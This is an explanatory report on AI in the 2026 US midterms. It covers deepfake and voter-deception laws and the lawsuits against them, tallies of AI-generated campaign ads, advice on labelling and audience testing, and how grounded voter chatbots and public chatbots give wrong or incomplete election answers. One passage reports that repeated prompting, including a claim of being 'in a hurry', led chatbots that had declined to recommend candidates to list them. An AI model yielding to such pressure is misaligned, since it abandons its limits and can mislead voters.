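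Carroll is therefore right that the deepfake laws don't cover this kind of error, but extending them to text messages would not solve the problem. Deepfake and voter-deception laws mostly punish people who knew, or should have known, that they were spreading something false, so neither covers an accidental error that no human saw.

Even deliberate deception about voting has proved hard to punish. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. New Hampshire had no law on AI in political messages, so prosecutors charged Steven Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, with 13 counts of voter suppression and 13 of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025. According to Powers Gardner and Cleland, his defence argued that the national party had not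 sanctioned the primary and that Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot. The Federal Communications Commission did fine him $6 million under its caller ID rules.

Federal prosecutors have used a conspiracy law from the years after the Civil War against people who deceived voters. In 2025 an appeals court overturned their best-known conviction, that of Douglass Mackey, who had posted images in 2016 telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. The judges found no proof that he had conspired with anyone.

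The Eighth Circuit also limited Minnesota's voter-deception law shortly before the midterms. The Minnesota Voters Alliance, a conservative group, argues that the state constitution denies the vote to felons still serving their sentences, and it feared prosecution for saying so. A district judge had upheld the law, but the appeals court partly reversed her on 20 August in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (2026). According to the summary in LAW.co's *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Keith Ellison* (2026), the judges held that the ban on knowingly false statements about voter eligibility violated the First Amendment when the state applied it to the Alliance's political speech.

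Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026) stresses that the injunction protects only the Alliance and its members. Eligibility can also be open to legal and political argument, unlike the address of a polling place. The ruling would therefore offer little protection to a campaign that deliberately sent voters to the wrong polling place.

### Complaints in 2026

Hermani found that AI-generated ads had led to only one campaign finance complaint in Michigan by mid-July, about two years after the state's law took effect, although candidates had released such ads. Perry Johnson, another Republican candidate for governor, released one in which he dodged punches from his rival John James. Nesbitt's ad showed him driving a tractor towards Governor Gretchen Whitmer, who had fallen to the ground.

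The low number of complaints could mean that campaigns were following the law. Nesbitt's ad was alarming, but it had a label, which an AI version of the state's attorney general read aloud. Or opponents may have decided that a possible $500 fine wasn't worth the time it takes to file a complaint. One complaint is too few to tell which explanation is right.

In Montana, Accountability in State Government, a political committee independent of any candidate, altered photographs of candidates for its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates filed complaints under the state's deepfake law, and the Commissioner of Political Practices told the committee that he was investigating, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The committee and its treasurer, former Republican legislator Dan Bartel, sued in May 2026.

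The commissioner then said that he would dismiss the three complaints. Judge Susan Watters ruled that this did not end the case, because the committee still had reason to fear enforcement. On 16 September, 12 days into the window for the general election, she barred state officials from enforcing the law against the committee and Bartel. The ruling allowed them to run the ads they had planned for legislative races, as Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*.

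Watters limited her order to the people who had sued, citing *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that restricts how far such orders can extend. Every other campaign in Montana still had to obey the law, despite headlines that the court had blocked it.

### The free speech cases

Watters treated Montana's law as a restriction on the content and viewpoint of speech. The law required labels on negative ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), so a fake that flattered a candidate apparently needed none. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws, so the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Watters accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but ruled that the law was not narrow enough.

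California had lost for much the same reason. Its AB 2839 prohibited materially deceptive election content from 120 days before an election until 60 days after it, and allowed almost anyone who received the content to sue. Satirists could publish deepfakes only if they labelled them. Kohls sued, and a federal court blocked the law in October 2024. Judge John Mendez struck it down for good in August 2025. The District Court's *Kohls v Bonta* opinion calls the dispute a case of first impression, meaning no earlier decision had settled the question.

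Mendez found that the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. He considered counterspeech, meaning replies that expose a fake, a less restrictive way to protect elections. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that the law also forced people to speak by making them label their jokes. Mendez wrote that deepfakes arguably pose significant risks to elections, but that "California cannot preemptively sterilize political content", according to The Washington Times (2025).

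A second California law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. X, Musk's social network, joined the challenge, and Mendez struck that law down too, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reports. He relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Section 230 does not protect a campaign from liability for an ad it made itself.

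After these rulings, California still requires political committees to label AI-generated ads under AB 2355, which Kohls had not challenged. By August 2026, state lawmakers were working on new rules, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026). One ad that summer showed Governor Gavin Newsom operating a robotic Democratic Party machine that picks his successor.

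Minnesota's deepfake law has survived so far, but no court has ruled on whether it is constitutional. Kohls and Franson sued in September 2024 and asked for a preliminary injunction a few weeks later. By then the law was 16 months old, and Franson had voted for it. The district judge refused the injunction because of the delay, and the Eighth Circuit agreed in February 2026. The plaintiffs had hoped the appeals judges would address the constitutional question, but the judges replied that their court "does not sit to dispense guidance". In March, the plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case.

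Attorney General Keith Ellison defended the state's law with a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a professor, meant to show that free debate could not counteract deepfakes. Hancock had used ChatGPT to help write the declaration, which cited an academic article that did not exist. The judge excluded it and wrote that Ellison had a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" to check what he filed, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Carroll asks campaigns to accept the same responsibility for every message they send.

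X brought its own case against Minnesota. Judge Laura Provinzino first paused the company's constitutional claims in 2025 to wait for the appeal by Kohls and Franson, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). On 2 December 2025, she ruled that X lacked standing to challenge the law under Section 230, and she dismissed its Fourteenth Amendment claim, FindLaw reports. Its First Amendment claim is on hold.

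A court struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026, according to Powers Gardner and Cleland. Texas's 2019 ban on deepfake videos remains law. It has not faced a challenge like the one in California, but a Texas appeals court has struck down a broader provision of the same statute.

Campaigns have little reason to ignore these laws, because most states require labels and courts have been harder on bans than on label requirements. Montana's law shows that a label requirement can fail in court too, particularly if it singles out criticism. But a campaign that challenges such a law has to pay for the lawsuit, and Franson's experience suggests that it should not wait until an election is near to sue.

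### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In 2025, the bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contained a ten-year ban on state laws that restrict or regulate AI models, according to slides by NCSL. The ban could have overridden many state deepfake laws. Michigan's would have been more exposed than a law that mentions no technology, because it applies only to content made with AI. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1.

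In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Its mandate is broad enough to cover election deepfake laws, but private plaintiffs filed the lawsuits in California, Minnesota and Montana. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute has represented plaintiffs in all three states. For a campaign in 2026, free speech lawsuits were a more practical reason than the task force to check whether a law still applied.

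### Whether to regulate deception or the technology

Powers Gardner and Cleland argued in Tech Policy Press on election day that legislators should stop defining AI and then restricting it. A deceiver can get around a narrow definition by switching tools, while a broad one covers ordinary photo editing. In their view, conduct that is lawful without AI should generally stay lawful with it, and using AI should not make unlawful conduct acceptable.

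These laws would punish people who lie about the date, place or method of voting, pose as a candidate or an election official, invent an endorsement or hide who paid for a message. The sender would have to know that the statement was false and intend to deceive voters or keep them from voting. The laws would apply just before voting, mainly to campaigns, committees and paid consultants, and would protect parody and news reporting. A call giving the wrong election date would break such a law whether the voice was an actor's or AI-generated.

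Their constitutional argument is stronger than their argument about technology. The California law they use as their main example did not depend on AI, and they acknowledge that it was "less a technology ban than a deception ban". It failed because it covered too much speech for too long. They also describe legislators as defining the technology and then banning it, which fits few states, since 28 of the 31 require labels. They prefer disclosure to prohibition where disclosure is enough, but they want the same disclosure rules for ads made by people and by algorithms, so a law that requires a label only for AI would not meet their standard.

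Kramer's acquittal is awkward for them because New Hampshire charged him under laws against conduct, much as they recommend. They take the case as evidence against badly fitting laws, not as a reason to write laws about AI. That is reasonable, but a deepfake law covering imitations of any real person's voice would not have depended on whether Biden was a declared candidate.

Public Citizen, which supports deepfake laws, warns that someone could release a deepfake days or even hours before an election, leaving no time to debunk it. This is the best argument against relying on counterspeech, as Mendez prefers, because counterspeech works only if it reaches people before they vote. Penelope Tsernoglou, the Democratic legislator who sponsored Michigan's law, told Hermani that AI is advancing so fast that the state has to guard against bad actors, misuse and recklessness.

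The argument from speed supports a short window better than California's 180 days, and Powers Gardner and Cleland also want to limit the law to the last days before voting. The two sides disagree more about recklessness. Maryland's law can apply to someone who spreads a fake without caring whether it is real, while Powers Gardner and Cleland would require proof that the sender knew it was fake. Their version would be more likely to survive a court challenge, but the campaign whose chatbot sent a voter to a closed polling place would face no legal penalty.

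## Deciding whether to run AI-generated ads and how to label them

Most state deepfake laws allow ads to show an invented scene if they carry the required label, and Georgia law doesn't require a label. Campaigns can therefore usually decide for themselves whether to run such ads. Many campaigns and outside groups ran them in 2026, and the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a research group that tracks political advertising, kept a count.

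### Three counts and a later total

The project published its first figures on 28 May. It had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, 20 of which first ran after the start of April. Sponsors had spent at least $19.7 million running them, about 1% of all spending on ads for Congress and governor up to then. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) put the total at 164 ads in early September. By 11 October sponsors had spent $137 million, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reported that this money paid for 220 ads in 34 states.

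| Published | Ads found | Spending | Ads from Republican or conservative sponsors | Ads with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| 15 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 27% |

After the election, the total spent promoting AI-generated ads rose to $187 million. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, credits the figure to Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, the journalism institute that owns the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Deck doesn't say who calculated the total, but calls it more than 3,000 times that of 2024. The $187 million figure probably comes from the Wesleyan researchers, because that ratio is consistent with their finding of less than $50,000 in such spending in the 2024 cycle.

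Deck also writes that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, but that figure more likely describes spending. In October the Republican share was 81% of ads and 88% of spending. For the share of ads to reach 90% by election day, the list would have had to grow from 220 ads to more than 400, with every new ad coming from a Republican sponsor. The share of spending had to rise by only two points.

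All these totals are too low because the researchers' methods favour conspicuous ads. They followed news reports about AI-generated ads, searched for ads with an AI label, watched for deepfakes, and confirmed ads that their staff had flagged as looking AI-made. Rogelberg (2026) points out in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that AI sometimes just replaces stock footage, such as a handshake. The researchers could easily miss an ad like that if it had no label. The ones they did find are counted together with the deepfakes, so 220 is not the number of deepfakes.

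The comparison with 2024 also needs some caution, because the project may have searched less thoroughly for AI-generated ads that year. In May 2026, it described this search as a new line of analysis. But a less thorough search could hardly explain a jump from $50,000 to $137 million.

The bias towards conspicuous ads may also widen the measured gap between the parties. In October only 12% of the ads, about 26, came from Democrats, and the count would mostly miss any Democrats who used AI for backgrounds or voice-overs. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, thinks the gap is real. He attributes it to Republican voters' more favourable view of AI, which he links to support for building AI data centers from leaders such as President Trump. But Rogelberg cites a Gallup poll in which 63% of Republicans opposed a data center in their own area.

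The share of ads with an AI label fell from nearly half in May to about a quarter in October. Some of that fall probably comes from how the ads were found. In May the staff had only just begun checking ads themselves, so a label was one of the main ways an ad got onto the list. But the share kept falling after that, and only about nine of the 56 ads added between the September and October counts had a label.

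Sponsors also spent more, on average, on each unlabelled ad. Unlabelled ads made up 69% of the ads in September but 78% of the spending, which works out at roughly $550,000 per unlabelled ad and $345,000 per labelled one. Many of the unlabelled ads broke no law. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state laws for the missing labels.

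### Open caricature

Some of the ads could not have deceived anybody. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes one from Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, in which the Tooth Fairy can't find enough cash for the children and blames Governor Kathy Hochul. Mike Rogers, a Republican running for the Senate in Michigan, appeared in an AI-generated video as a superhero who fights crime and saves a cat. Oregon election officials had to consider whether a candidate's use of AI required a disclaimer under a state law that legislators wrote with deepfakes in mind (OPB, 2026).

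Caricature can also show real opponents. In January, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, who was challenging Senator John Cornyn in the Republican primary, released a 40-second clip of Cornyn dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. Deseret News called it obviously fabricated. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Paxton wrote in his post with the clip that Cornyn had called Crockett his "dance partner". Crockett's campaign complained that the ad attacked bipartisanship and ignored her record, but said little about the dancing.

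California governor Gavin Newsom was the best-known Democratic user of deepfakes, with frequent videos mocking Trump, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. The Democratic Party's national campaign committees had not followed the Senate Republicans' campaign committee in using deepfakes.

### Realistic fabrication

The Express Tribune reported that in November 2025 the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman who wanted to run against Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, released a deepfake of Ossoff. In the video, an imitation of his voice says he just voted to prolong the government shutdown and dismisses the harm to farmers. Ossoff had voted against Republican bills to reopen the government. Collins could have truthfully attacked him for those votes, but the video used an invented confession instead.

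Senate Leadership Fund, a group aligned with Senate Republicans, later ran ads showing an AI-generated Ossoff getting beauty treatments. The ads drew on news reports about his campaign's spending on hair and makeup. They had no AI label, and Ossoff demanded that they be taken down immediately.

James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was the target of at least three such ads, which departed from the record in different ways. The National Republican Senatorial Committee showed an AI-generated Talarico reading posts he had actually written. Citizens for Sanity showed him dressed like Julie Andrews in *The Sound of Music*, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" (Tuquero, 2026, *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*). The costume and song made that ad easier to recognise as a stunt, although the singer looked like Talarico.

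Paxton's ad against Talarico, released after Paxton had won the nomination, is the hardest to classify. An AI-made Talarico scribbles in a Bible with a crayon and says, "In the beginning God was non-binary, and he wasn't a Christian." Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) describes the ad as realistic and says it had him deliver some of his most controversial remarks. Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated. Both can be true because the ad rewrote his views as mock scripture. A viewer who knew what Talarico had said about God and gender might recognise the exaggeration, but someone seeing him for the first time would have trouble telling his words from Paxton's.

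In New York, another Blakeman ad opens with two AI-generated people who introduce themselves as Hochul and the New York City mayor, Zohran Mamdani. A notice that Blakeman's campaign paid for the ad stays on screen for all 43 seconds, but nothing in the video mentions AI, according to the Associated Press article *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026). New York law requires an AI label, and the state's Democratic Party filed a complaint in August.

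One of the ugliest of these ads was also the most fully labelled, with both a written and a spoken notice that it was "created in whole or in part with the use of artificial ...". The ad, from a group called Front Line Action, showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, in a fake family photograph with the podcaster Hasan Piker and four women in niqabs. Another scene showed El-Sayed playing a board game with cards that included "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The group told CNN that the ad was "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and in reporting on him and people around him.

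In an ad from Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, an AI-generated version of Governor Josh Shapiro gives the disclosure himself, saying, "This ad was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers." He then says that data center interests gave him $5 million before he fast-tracked their projects. Viewers therefore hear the disclosure from the same fake Shapiro who makes the claims the campaign wants them to believe.

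### Why campaigns make them

Republicans told Axios in the spring that AI-generated ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones. Political strategists quoted by The Express Tribune said the ads can persuade people and suit satire, since a short visual joke is easy to share. They also wanted campaigns to use the tools ethically. Speed matters because campaigns work to fixed dates. With AI, a team that would once have needed a crew and actors can answer a news story with a video the same day.

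The saving matters less for large television campaigns. By October, an average of about $620,000 had been spent on showing each ad on the Wesleyan list, and using AI to make an ad doesn't reduce that expense. A few very large purchases probably raise the average. A candidate for county commissioner who could never afford a film crew may be able to make a video only by using AI.

Some operatives told Axios that deepfakes were risky for their sponsors. They said most voters could now tell what was real, so viewers might dismiss the ads as AI slop or decide that the sponsors were dishonest. An October Scripps News poll suggests that the operatives overestimated voters, 43% of whom said that AI ads had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, 2026). The true figure could be higher, because people who are still fooled can't report it, or lower, because some respondents may have been thinking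 of AI videos that weren't ads.

Greenwood reports a survey by the AAPC's foundation in which 95% of likely voters found it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something he never said, and 84% objected to an AI-generated voice that sounded like the campaign's own candidate. A campaign could clone its candidate's voice with her consent, break no deepfake law, and still do something most likely voters say they object to.

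But disapproval in a poll doesn't mean lost votes. Ridout warned that voters who recognise an ad as AI-generated may still absorb its misinformation. If he is right, an ad could offend voters and still persuade them, and a poll that measures only disapproval would miss the persuasion.

The ads also take up the time of the candidates they target. KEYT reported that Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis, answered the Republican committee's ad by describing the Republicans as scared of Talarico and contrasting opponents who made deepfakes "to mislead Texans" with a candidate who was uniting them. After the Bible ad, Talarico told NBC that he had tried in the legislature to ban such videos. He turned the fakes into an argument about honesty, but he also had to use an interview to respond to his opponent's ad. Ridout expects candidates to spend more time on rebuttals and less on their own platforms.

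Unlike a school board candidate targeted by a deepfake, Talarico had the advertising budget to be heard. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that he and allied groups had spent nearly $30 million on advertising since the May runoff, while pro-Paxton groups had spent less than $3 million.

### Who appears, and whether viewers would believe it

A campaign deciding on an ad should first list every real person the ad shows or imitates. An ad that uses only fictional characters, such as the Tooth Fairy, needs no further checks of this kind. The list should include relatives and private citizens as well as the opponent. The board game scene in Michigan, for example, also depicted El-Sayed's half-sister, who was not on the ballot. The campaign should also list its own candidate, given what voters say about cloned voices.

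If a real person does appear in the ad, the campaign next needs to determine whether viewers would take the scene as real. The people who made the ad are poor judges of this because they know which parts are fake. The campaign can show it once to people outside the office and ask them what happened in it, without mentioning AI. They should watch on a phone, as voters will, and some should see only a five-second clip.

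Such a test can use a small sample. Suppose that 20 of 200 viewers, or 10%, believe that the opponent really spoke the words. If the 200 resemble the electorate, the true share is probably between about 7% and 15%. An ad that reaches 500,000 people would then deceive between 35,000 and 75,000 of them. The campaign should decide what share it will tolerate before it runs the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever result it got.

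Realism also depends on what the audience already knows. Viewers don't need a label to know that Cornyn and Crockett didn't waltz through Washington, but they don't know a little-known state legislative candidate's voice or manner well enough to spot a fake. A campaign in a small race should therefore be stricter than a Senate campaign, though it usually has fewer people who can reject an ad.

### Whether the claim is true

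An ad can make a true claim with an invented scene or a false one with a real photograph, so the campaign should write down, in one plain sentence, what it expects viewers to believe after watching, and put a source next to it. "Ossoff voted against reopening the government" would pass this check. "Ossoff doesn't care about farmers" is an opinion, and a narrator could present it as one. "Ossoff said he doesn't care about farmers," which is what the Collins video conveyed, is false.

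A campaign can fix the hospital video from the check of state laws in the same way. If the opponent voted to cut the county hospital's budget, a narrator can say so over an AI-made image of an empty ward, with a label. The attack is still strong, but it leaves out the made-up promise to close the hospital.

The Republican committee's ad shows a realistic AI Talarico reading his posts, with a tone and facial expression that viewers will attribute to him. Defenders of the ad can fairly point out that he wrote the posts. Campaigns have also long used actors to voice opponents' words, but an actor is obviously someone else. If the posts are damaging enough, the campaign can show them on screen with their dates.

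A strict but workable rule follows from these cases: the campaign would run no realistic scene in which an opponent says or does something they didn't, even with a label. This rule would have blocked the Collins video and the board game but allowed Paxton's waltz and Blakeman's Tooth Fairy. The campaign would lose some effective satire that is close to realistic. The Garrity ad, in which a talking governor praises data centers, may be an example. The campaign could still make most of these jokes in a cartoon style.

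### What the label says and how long it stays

Where state law doesn't set a label's wording, campaigns have some evidence to guide their choice. New York University's 2024 study *In Disclaimers We Trust* tested labels that Michigan and Florida require. Michigan's label describes the video as manipulated, while Florida's mentions artificial intelligence. One of the researchers told Marketplace (2024) that the two labels produced quite different responses. When asked which technology had made the ads, people who saw Michigan's label or no label mostly chose things like video editing rather than AI.

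The word "manipulated" leaves out how the campaign made the pictures, and a general notice about AI, like the one in the El-Sayed ad, leaves out which scenes never happened. A campaign free to choose its wording could write, "AI made this scene. He never said these words." If the campaign finds that label too damaging to use, the ad probably relies on viewers believing the scene is real.

The study's participants lived through a campaign with almost no AI-generated ads. Voters who saw hundreds of them in 2026 may suspect AI much sooner, so a campaign that relies on the 2024 results should ask its own viewers the same question.

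Marketplace also reported that labels might backfire on the candidates who use them. If that still holds, a campaign that labels its ads is at a disadvantage against a rival that doesn't, which would help explain why nearly three quarters of the ads had no label. It would also strengthen the case for a binding standard for every campaign in a race, rather than letting each one decide whether to label.

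The label should stay on screen for as long as the invented scene does. In a 30-second online ad, anyone who stops watching after 20 seconds will miss a notice shown only in the last three. The payment notice in Blakeman's park video stayed up throughout, so an AI label can too. The label should also be part of the picture, not the accompanying post. Minnesota legislator Mary Franson shared a copy of the Harris parody that had lost its label, and any ad effective enough for people to copy faces the same risk. A spoken notice helps people who can hear the ad but aren't watching it, and it should be in a different voice from that of the person imitated.

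Some labels are also part of the joke. One Blakeman ad opens with the words "We asked AI what a truthful Kathy Hochul ad would look like." Viewers who see only a later clip, in which a man outside a police precinct offers Hochul crack, miss that label and have to work out for themselves that the ad is AI-generated.

### Did the ads win votes?

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that the party that paid for most of the AI-generated ads lost control of Congress. Results were mixed in two Republican primaries in May. Paxton, who had mocked Cornyn with the dancing video, defeated him on 26 May. Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky, whose supporters had used the AI-made elephant, lost his primary a week earlier.

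These results can't show whether the ads worked. Trump's endorsements of Paxton and of Massie's opponent, Ed Gallrein, would explain the two primary results even if the AI-generated ads had no effect. In the general election, voters' anger over data centers helped Democrats, according to Chow. An AI-generated ad may also have gained or cost its sponsor a point without changing who won.

Spending also complicates the picture, and it can shift quickly. In the Texas Senate race, soon after Fortune described Talarico's large advantage, ad spending passed $112 million for 8 to 27 September alone, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026). Outside groups paid for 82.5% of it, and Paxton's own campaign spent almost nothing. Texas voters saw the crayon and the Bible among thousands of other ads from many sponsors.

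A campaign's finances and its chances of winning also affect whether it uses AI. A campaign short of money may use AI because it is cheap, and one that is behind may run a shocking ad because it has little to lose. If such campaigns lose more often than others, the ads will look ineffective even if they helped. AI-generated ads can also look more effective than they were if a party committee pays for them mainly in races it expects to win.

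An experiment avoids these problems by randomly assigning participants to groups. One group would see no ad, a second an ordinary ad, a third an AI-generated ad making the same claim, and a fourth the same AI-generated ad with its label. Comparing the second and third groups would show the effect of using AI, and comparing the third and fourth would show how the label affects support for both candidates. All participants should learn afterwards which scenes were fake.

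The experiment is difficult to run because it needs so many people. Researchers would need about 9,800 in each group, or some 39,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point change in support, from 50% to 48%, at the usual 5% significance level. A test with 500 people per group could reliably detect only a shift of about nine points or more, which is far larger than a campaign should expect from one ad. Very few campaigns could pay for the full experiment on their own, but a party committee that spends millions showing these ads could.

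## Keeping an AI system's answers to voters accurate

A campaign can't review every text its AI system sends to voters, so it needs other ways to keep the answers accurate. In Harbath's May 2026 survey of campaign professionals, 75% named inaccurate or misleading output as their biggest concern about AI, according to Anchor Change.

The usual protection is grounding, which means having the system answer from documents the campaign supplies instead of from what the model learned in training. Carroll's rule in Campaigns & Elections that AI should use approved materials and stay off the open internet in effect requires grounding. Grounding makes invented answers less likely, but the replies still depend on the quality of the documents and of the search that finds them.

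### How a grounded system answers "Where do I vote?"

Before launch, staff gather the approved materials, such as the candidate's platform and the county's page on polling places. Software splits them into passages of a paragraph or so. It usually also converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages about similar things have similar numbers. When a voter texts "Where do I vote?", the system typically goes through four steps:

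1. It identifies the subject and any missing details. The question is about polling places, and the answer depends on the voter's address, which the text doesn't contain. The system can ask for the address or take it from the voter file.
2. It converts the question into an embedding too, and retrieves the handful of passages whose numbers are closest.
3. It gives the language model the question and those passages, with an instruction to answer from them alone. The model writes a reply.
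4. A check, often a second model, compares the reply with the passages. If they support every statement, the system sends the reply. If they don't, it declines to answer or hands the voter to a member of staff.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system finds passages relevant to a voter's question and instructs a model to answer from them. The model is the same kind that runs a public chatbot. The instruction makes the model much more likely to keep to the passages, but it can still add something from its training.

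### Where the steps fail

The address can be wrong before the search begins. People who have just moved have good reason to ask where they vote, and their addresses are the most likely to be out of date in the voter file. The phone may also belong to someone else in the household, or to a stranger who now has the number.

The search can then return a passage about the wrong county. Neighbouring counties often describe their polling places in nearly the same words, so the embeddings are also nearly the same. The model writes an answer from the wrong county's page, and the answer passes the check because it matches the passage. Software can prevent most of these errors by excluding passages about other counties before it searches, provided staff have labelled each passage with its county.

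An outdated page passes the check in the same way. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found several such errors in public chatbots. Five of the six models they tested gave an old deadline for Arizona voters to fix a ballot signature that doesn't match the one on file. The old deadline was five business days after election day, but the 2026 rule allowed only five calendar days. Election day was a Tuesday, so a voter who followed the old rule could have been two days late.

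The models' answers about Minnesota often included the claim that an absentee ballot witness must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, although since 2024 any adult US citizen can be the witness. That error makes voting look harder than it is, and a voter who believes it may give up. A campaign can reduce the risk by giving every passage the system searches an expiry date and a person responsible for it. For example, the page on registering online should stop appearing in the system's searches once the deadline passes.

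Sometimes the approved materials don't contain the answer. A similarity search still returns the closest passage unless the designers set a minimum score. A voter who has lost her mail ballot may get instructions for requesting a first ballot instead of a replacement. The model may also fill the gap from its training, which is risky with election rules. When chatbots cited no sources, probably because they had not searched for any, de la Fuente and colleagues rated only a third of the answers complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish.

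A model can also leave out a fact that it gives correctly when asked about it directly. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but a ballot without it can still count because officials can check the signature instead. When the researchers asked about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained the signature check. A campaign that tests its system with questions copied from the headings of its own documents will therefore get results that make the system look better than it is.

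Voters can also get a system to go beyond its material over several messages. NPR asked five public chatbots which candidates to vote for in New York, and all of them declined at first. After two or three prompts, including a statement that the user was "in a hurry", four of the five listed candidates, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). A campaign's system might correctly decline to tell a man with a criminal conviction whether he can vote, then guess when he asks again and mentions that the polls close in an hour.

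### Tests of public chatbots in the 2026 cycle

In the newest large test, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) hired the firm Dewey Digital to put common election questions, taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, to seven AI products. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline or make a similar mistake (Gardner 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

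Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because IFPG did part of its research through an API, which lets software use a model directly. Bot Mutiny reports that IFPG replied that it had checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the web and found them comparable. Testing through an API makes the research more relevant to campaigns, since texting products normally use their models that way too.

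*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) tested six chatbots for The Washington Post, using addresses in every US county. Of the more than 3,000 guides the chatbots produced, 48% did not name the address's congressional district. Of the guides that did, 22% named the wrong one, which is about 11% of all the guides. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, mainly because they rarely named a district. An error rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports how often the system did not answer.

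For Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT relied on a small website that had put the county in the wrong district. The site labels much of its content as AI-generated, and its owner told the Post, "I'm just a guy with a laptop." Carroll's ban on the open internet would have prevented this error, but not if a campaign volunteer had copied the same mistake into the approved materials.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's June test gives the most detail about its method. For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five based on false or disputed claims. They put each question once to each of six models, in English and in Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. They had already compiled the correct answers to the ordinary questions from official sources. Seven analysts then graded the models' answers to those questions with help from an AI model.

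In English, 12% of the answers to ordinary questions were outdated or inaccurate. Another 16% were broadly right but ambiguous or missing something a voter might need, such as a deadline. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. Across all models, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish answers left more out. The models did much better with false claims, refuting them in 91% of the English answers.

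The researchers chose the states partly because their rules had recently changed or might soon change, so the 12% probably overstates the national rate. But IFPG found a similar rate four months later with different questions and a different mix of products, so it is hard to attribute either result to its method alone.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) seems to contradict both. The group found errors in 6.9% of answers from Google's AI and 8.2% from ChatGPT in autumn 2025, then none in 402 answers from January and February 2026. However, at least 79 of the 402 were only lists of links from Google, which make no claims to check. The second round also covered only three states. The group graded incomplete answers separately and did not count omissions as errors, though ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

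Tests that ask other questions have found much higher error rates. In a May test by Forum AI, nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That test covered the news in general, so it is a poor guide to how chatbots answer questions about polling places. In January 2024, experts and election officials judged half of the answers from several models inaccurate, according to AIDP's *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024). Even GPT-4, the best of those models, was wrong in one answer out of five, though chatbots have probably improved since then.

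### Evidence on grounded systems

These tests all examined products for the general public, so their rates don't apply directly to a campaign's system. A system limited to a few well-kept documents could do much better than a chatbot that searches the whole web. It could also do worse, because it can't look up a rule that is missing from the documents the campaign gave it.

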